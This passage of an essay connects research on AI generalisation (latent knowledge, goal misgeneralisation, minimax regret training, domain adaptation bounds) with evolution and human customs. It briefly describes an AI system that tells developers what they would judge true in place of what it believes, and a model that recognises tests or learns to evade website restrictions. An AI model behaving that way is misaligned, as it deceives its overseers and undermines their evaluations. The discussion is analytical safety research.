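*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument that applies to honesty. It shows that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want it to say what it believes, even about things they can't observe themselves, but it can also earn full marks by predicting which answer they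 would judge to be true. Both strategies give the same answers while the developers judge correctly. They differ once the developers are wrong, for instance because a jammed gauge shows no wind during a gale and nobody has noticed. An honest system that had worked out that the gauge was stuck would report the gale, while a system that predicted the developers' judgement would report calm.

This doesn't mean that training will usually produce the dishonest kind. It also doesn't rule out methods that use something besides behaviour, such as examining what happens inside the network. For a custom, the equivalent is finding out why it works. The village that stored its grain on a hill would have had the same good results whether the hill protected the grain from floods or let the wind keep it dry. Somebody who finds old flood marks in the valley learns that floods were the reason, which centuries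 of safe harvests could not show, and can tell that the new dam makes the custom unnecessary.

### Rare situations and tolerant training

Most shaping environments probably contain at least a few distinguishing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a few may not be enough when training aims for a high average reward, and that training against the worst case solves the problem under certain conditions. The two theorems use these symbols:

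| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | A single situation, such as a maze with a particular layout |
| Λ | A mix of situations, which fixes how often each θ comes up (Λ_train in training, Λ_deploy in deployment) |
| π | A policy, the agent's way of choosing actions |
| R and R̃ | The intended goal and the proxy goal, each in the form of a reward |
| V(π, Λ) | The average return of π on Λ by the standard of R, from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for a little less |
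| G(π, Λ) | The regret of π on Λ, which is the best average return any policy could earn there minus V(π, Λ) |
| C | The size of loss that makes a situation count as distinguishing |
| α and β | The share of distinguishing situations in training and in deployment, with α smaller than β |
| ε | The tolerance, or how far below the best possible result a policy may fall and still pass |

A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for R̃ is also best for R. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for R̃ falls short of the best possible return for R by more than C.

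The theorem about average reward applies when training accepts any policy whose V(π, Λ_train) is within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible V(π, Λ_deploy) by more than β × C.

Suppose the maximum loss in any situation is 1 and the tolerance for average loss in training is 0.02. Distinguishing situations make up 1.5% of training and 90% of deployment, and a proxy-pursuing policy loses more than 0.8 in each of them. In the rest of training it does as well as any policy, so its average training loss is at most 0.015 and it passes. In deployment, its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

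If distinguishing situations made up 2.5% of training, the same policy would lose more than 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 on average and would fail. A process that could find the exact best policy, with no tolerance, would reject it however rare those situations were, as long as there were some. The danger thus comes from rarity and tolerance together. The theorem shows only that a bad policy can be among the acceptable ones, and whether training finds it depends on the learning method.

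The alternative, minimax regret, is to minimize the largest regret that π could have on any mix of situations (its worst-case regret). By the theorem for this method, if π comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, then G(π, Λ_deploy) ≤ ε. With the same tolerance, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.02 rather than more than 0.72.

If the agent can see which situation it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every situation, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of situations, and therefore in each situation separately, since a mix can consist of just one. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best on every possible mix is a minimax regret policy, whatever method produced it.

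Training the agent on the situations where it earns least can leave it stuck with impossible mazes. If walls surround the cheese in a maze, every agent earns 0, so a program that selects for low returns would keep choosing that maze although nobody can learn anything from it. In experiments, this kind of training failed to produce agents that were competent in any maze. Regret avoids the problem because it is 0 in an impossible maze, where no policy could have done better.

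The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, nothing shows which, and the agent can open only one. Even the best policy has an average regret of 0.5. If the search includes such cases, the worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5, and training need not remove smaller regrets elsewhere. So the guaranteed limit on regret rises from 0.02 to 0.52 even in situations where the agent can see everything. Hayek's two sorts of world raise a similar difficulty, because people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a friend or a business will make mistakes that practice can't remove.

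### Testing the theorems in mazes

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks in mazes 13 squares wide. In the first, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. In the second, it was nearly always on a dish, and the agent's view of the maze contained six copies of the dish's position to encourage it to follow the dish. The third was the keys and chests game. The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and some runs had none.

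With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal unless it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of the training mazes, or about 1% in the dish task. They were still skilful enough to reach the corner or the dish. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference, so the share needed evidently varies by task.

For minimax regret, the researchers used programs that estimate the agent's regret in each maze, store the 4,096 mazes with the highest regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced program also makes altered copies of the stored mazes, for example by adding or removing walls. In the corner task, all of these methods worked when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. When given exact regret values, the advanced program kept agents pursuing the intended goal in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was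 distinguishing.

Exact regret is hard to calculate outside such small worlds, because it depends on the best result anyone could have achieved. In the keys and chests game, the researchers calculated it by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. The more realistic method uses the best result so far in that maze instead. If a maze has three chests within reach but no attempt has opened more than one, an agent that opens one appears to have no regret, although it could have opened two more. With this estimate, the advanced program did worse in the keys and chests game than ordinary training did. Even in the corner task, maps of the agents' results showed places where some agents would still miss the cheese.

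When training contained no mazes that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, the programs had nothing to store or copy, and the agents pursued the proxy goal. A version that could also move the cheese overcame this by creating the missing mazes, but only because someone had listed the cheese's position among the things that might change.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the new situation lies within the space the search covers and the reward is correct there. A faulty reward could make the search harmful. If the scoring rewarded an AI system for evading a website's restrictions, a search for high-regret tasks would select those where the system stopped at a restriction, and training on them would teach it not to stop. Meeting both conditions may also require a more extensive search for safe behaviour than for skill if, as Slutzky and colleagues argue, the right action changes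 more sharply between tasks when it has to be safe.

If developers have no training situations that distinguish the intended disposition from similar ones, they could instead train an agent to detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert, at some cost. They can also test the finished model in as many new situations as they can invent, but the results are weaker evidence if the model identifies a situation as a likely test.

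### Droughts, swindlers and old customs

A custom can also survive selection despite occasional failures, because the group that follows it can still thrive. Suppose farmers plant only the crop with the highest yield, although it fails in a drought. If 1.5% of years are dry, they lose 15 harvests in a thousand years and do better than their cautious neighbours in the other 985. The custom will probably spread, but its success is little evidence that it would work in a climate where nine years out of ten are dry. Another thousand years would add 15 droughts without changing their share, so the custom would survive just as easily.

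This comparison assumes that good years can make up for bad ones, as they do in the theorem, where the loss in any situation is at most 1, but no number of good years can make up for extinction. If the single crop gave a village only an even chance of surviving each drought, the village would have about one chance in 33,000 of surviving 15 of them. A village that has survived 15 droughts with the same crop has therefore probably found some protection against drought. Survival is good evidence of protection against dangers that returned many times and destroyed whoever was unprepared, but much weaker evidence of protection against dangers that used to be rare and that people could live through.

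Some customs have also been tested by something like a search for the worst case. Swindlers look for situations in which honest traders lose the most, so a rule of contract that has survived centuries of swindling, with repairs by courts along the way, has been tested harder than it would have been by ordinary trading alone. That history is a better reason to rely on contract law than its age is. But swindlers search only where they can make money, so they had no reason to test whether the old doctrine about the air above private land would still work once there were aircraft.

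A search improves a disposition only if selection or learning then acts on its results. Food companies that test recipes to see which sell best are searching for what most strongly appeals to the human liking for sweetness. Their search can't correct that liking, because human genes change far more slowly than recipes.

### Gene networks that produced bodies they were never selected for

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to show that natural selection can prepare organisms for conditions they have not met if those conditions have the same underlying structure as the old ones. The conventional view in biology, according to *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015), is that natural selection can't do this.

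The researchers simulated a network of genes that turn an embryo into an adult with 16 traits by switching each other on and off. The traits were divided into four groups, representing insect organs such as antennae and wings. In each group, one combination of traits stood for a complete organ and another for its absence. The researchers used these combinations to define eight target bodies, but selected the network for only three of them, one at a time. A mutation survived only if it made the network fitter under the current target, so nothing in the simulation favoured preparing for later targets. After 24 million generations, they started the network from 5,000 random states and recorded which bodies it produced.

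| Target changed every | Bodies the network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One body, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three bodies it had never been selected for |
| 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| 4 million generations | The first target only |

When the target changed every two generations, the network had no time to adapt to any of the three targets. It produced a compromise body, in which each organ was present if most of the targets had it. When the target changed very slowly, the network adapted so strongly to the earliest targets that it never learned the later ones. At the intermediate rate, it learned all three and recombined their parts, but it still produced the three original bodies too often. No rate of change led it to produce all eight bodies.

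In the next experiment, the target changed every 20,000 generations. At first, the network became better at producing both the three familiar targets and the unseen ones. Later it kept improving on the familiar targets but got worse at the unseen ones, because it was memorising the particular bodies that selection had favoured. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting.

Two changes to the simulation reduced the memorising. Adding noise, a small random change to the target in every generation, postponed it but didn't prevent it. The other change was a penalty on connections between genes. A penalty that mainly discouraged strong connections helped about as much as noise did. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked far better, and the network then produced all eight bodies, five of which it had never been selected for. If this penalty was too high, the network learned nothing.

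A small fitness penalty for each connection helps because three examples are bound to contain coincidences. Suppose every familiar body with antennae also has forewings. A network that links the genes for antennae to the genes for wings will fit those examples slightly better, but it will hardly ever produce either organ without the other. Such connections between organs are useful only while the coincidence lasts, whereas those within an organ help with any target. With the penalty, only the reliably useful connections are worth having.

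The result depends on all eight targets having the same structure. The successful network had narrowed its output from about 65,000 possible patterns to 16, the eight targets and their exact opposites, so it would have been very bad at producing half a wing. The penalty on connections also suited this environment because the organs varied independently. If a later environment had required forewings and hindwings to appear together, the same penalty would have discouraged a useful connection. The penalty therefore supplied the extra assumption that the indistinguishability argument requires, and here that assumption happened to be true.

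This suggests that, for human dispositions, a varied past matters more than a long one. A custom that has worked for fishermen, herders and town merchants depends less on the details of any one place, so a fourth kind of community has reason to try it. A custom practiced for just as long in a single valley may depend on details of the valley that nobody has noticed. More centuries there could even make it less suitable for other places, as happened to the network when it kept adapting to the same three targets. Similarly, if early humans lived in many kinds of society, as Singh and Glowacki propose, their instincts are more likely to suit another society made of familiar elements, such as kin, rivals and leaders. It is much less certain that prices count as a familiar element.

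The comparison with customs is loose, because the simulated population had a single average set of genes and no rival groups, whereas people choose whom to imitate and can explain to each other what a custom is for. But the memorising doesn't depend on these details, since it arises whenever a process rewards a close fit to a few examples.

### A limit on errors, and the part nobody can measure in advance

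Learning theory can put a number on how badly a rule might do after a change of environment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider rules that give yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter that one person trained and another now wants to use. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, they proved that

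error_T(*h*) ≤ error_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here *S* is the old environment, *T* is the new one, and *h* is any rule the learner could adopt. A rule's error is the share of cases it gets wrong. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in the old environment and at some rate in the new one, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. λ is the smallest sum of errors in the two environments that any single rule achieves.

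Suppose a filter misjudges 3% of the old user's mail. For any two filters, the share of mail they disagree on may differ between the two users, and the largest such difference is 8 percentage points, so ½*d* is 8%. The filter with the lowest combined error misjudges 1% of the old user's mail and 3% of the new user's, so λ is 4%. The first filter will then misjudge at most 3 + 8 + 4 = 15% of the new user's mail, though the actual figure may be much lower.

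The old user's marked messages are enough to estimate the 3% error. A sample of the new user's mail, even unmarked, is enough to estimate *d*, since a program can test how easily it can tell the two users' mail apart. But nobody can measure λ without knowing which messages the new user considers spam. If the new user hates the newsletters that the old one enjoyed, λ may be large even if both receive identical mail. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough correct answers from the new environment to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on the old environment. If the new environment doesn't exist yet, *d* is unknown as well.

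Both terms are necessary. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, a companion result by Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), considers learners that have no correct answers from the new environment. It proves that they have no guarantee of success unless the two environments contain similar cases and some single rule does well in both. It isn't enough for the right answer to each case to stay the same. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, but the paper shows that for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, this greatly improves the results in one and ruins them in the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes that a meaningful limit on error has to reflect differences in both the cases and the right answers.

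To apply the formula to Hayek's claim, suppose that everyone in a band knows each other and sharing is always right there. In a market, 10% of dealings are with acquaintances, where sharing is still right, and 90% are with strangers, where people should trade. If people can adopt only "always share" or "always trade", the rules disagree in every case in both environments, so *d* is 0. But neither rule suits both environments. "Always share" does best, with no errors in the band and a 90% error rate in the market, so λ is 90%.

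Suppose people can also adopt the rule "share with acquaintances and trade with strangers". This rule is never wrong, so λ falls to 0. But it disagrees with "always share" in none of the band's dealings and 90% of the market's, so ½*d* rises to 90%. With or without this rule, the limit on errors in the market is 90% for someone who made no mistakes in the band. Flexibility hasn't reduced the risk, because people with either sharing rule behave the same way in the band. But the risk is now in ½*d*, which people can measure. They can see that a market is full of strangers before they know how to treat them, so they have a reason to be careful.

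Some engineers try to reduce *d* by training a system to ignore whatever distinguishes the two environments. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that this also changes λ. In the example, if people learned to ignore whether someone is a stranger, *d* would fall back to 0, but λ would return to 90% because they could no longer follow the rule that suits both environments. The risk would be as large as before, but harder to see because the two environments would look alike to them.

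Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews. They trained programs to tell praise from complaints about one kind of product, then used them to judge reviews of clothing. They assumed that λ was negligible because words of praise mean much the same for any product. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowing the language rather than from the formula. The programs made more errors when the original product was less like clothing, as the theory predicts, although for books and DVDs the calculated limit on error was too high to be informative.

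According to the theory, a learner should ignore old examples once it has more new ones than the complexity of its rules divided by the square of the total difference between the environments. That difference combines ½*d*, λ and sampling error. The programs' rules had a complexity of 1,601, so with a difference of 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews. Beyond it, even an unlimited supply of reviews of other products would only make the predicted result worse. If the difference were 0.1, the old reviews would remain useful until there were about 160,000 new ones. A society that has kept a custom for a thousand years should therefore give those years a lot of weight when little has changed, but after a large change, a few years of direct experience may be the better guide.
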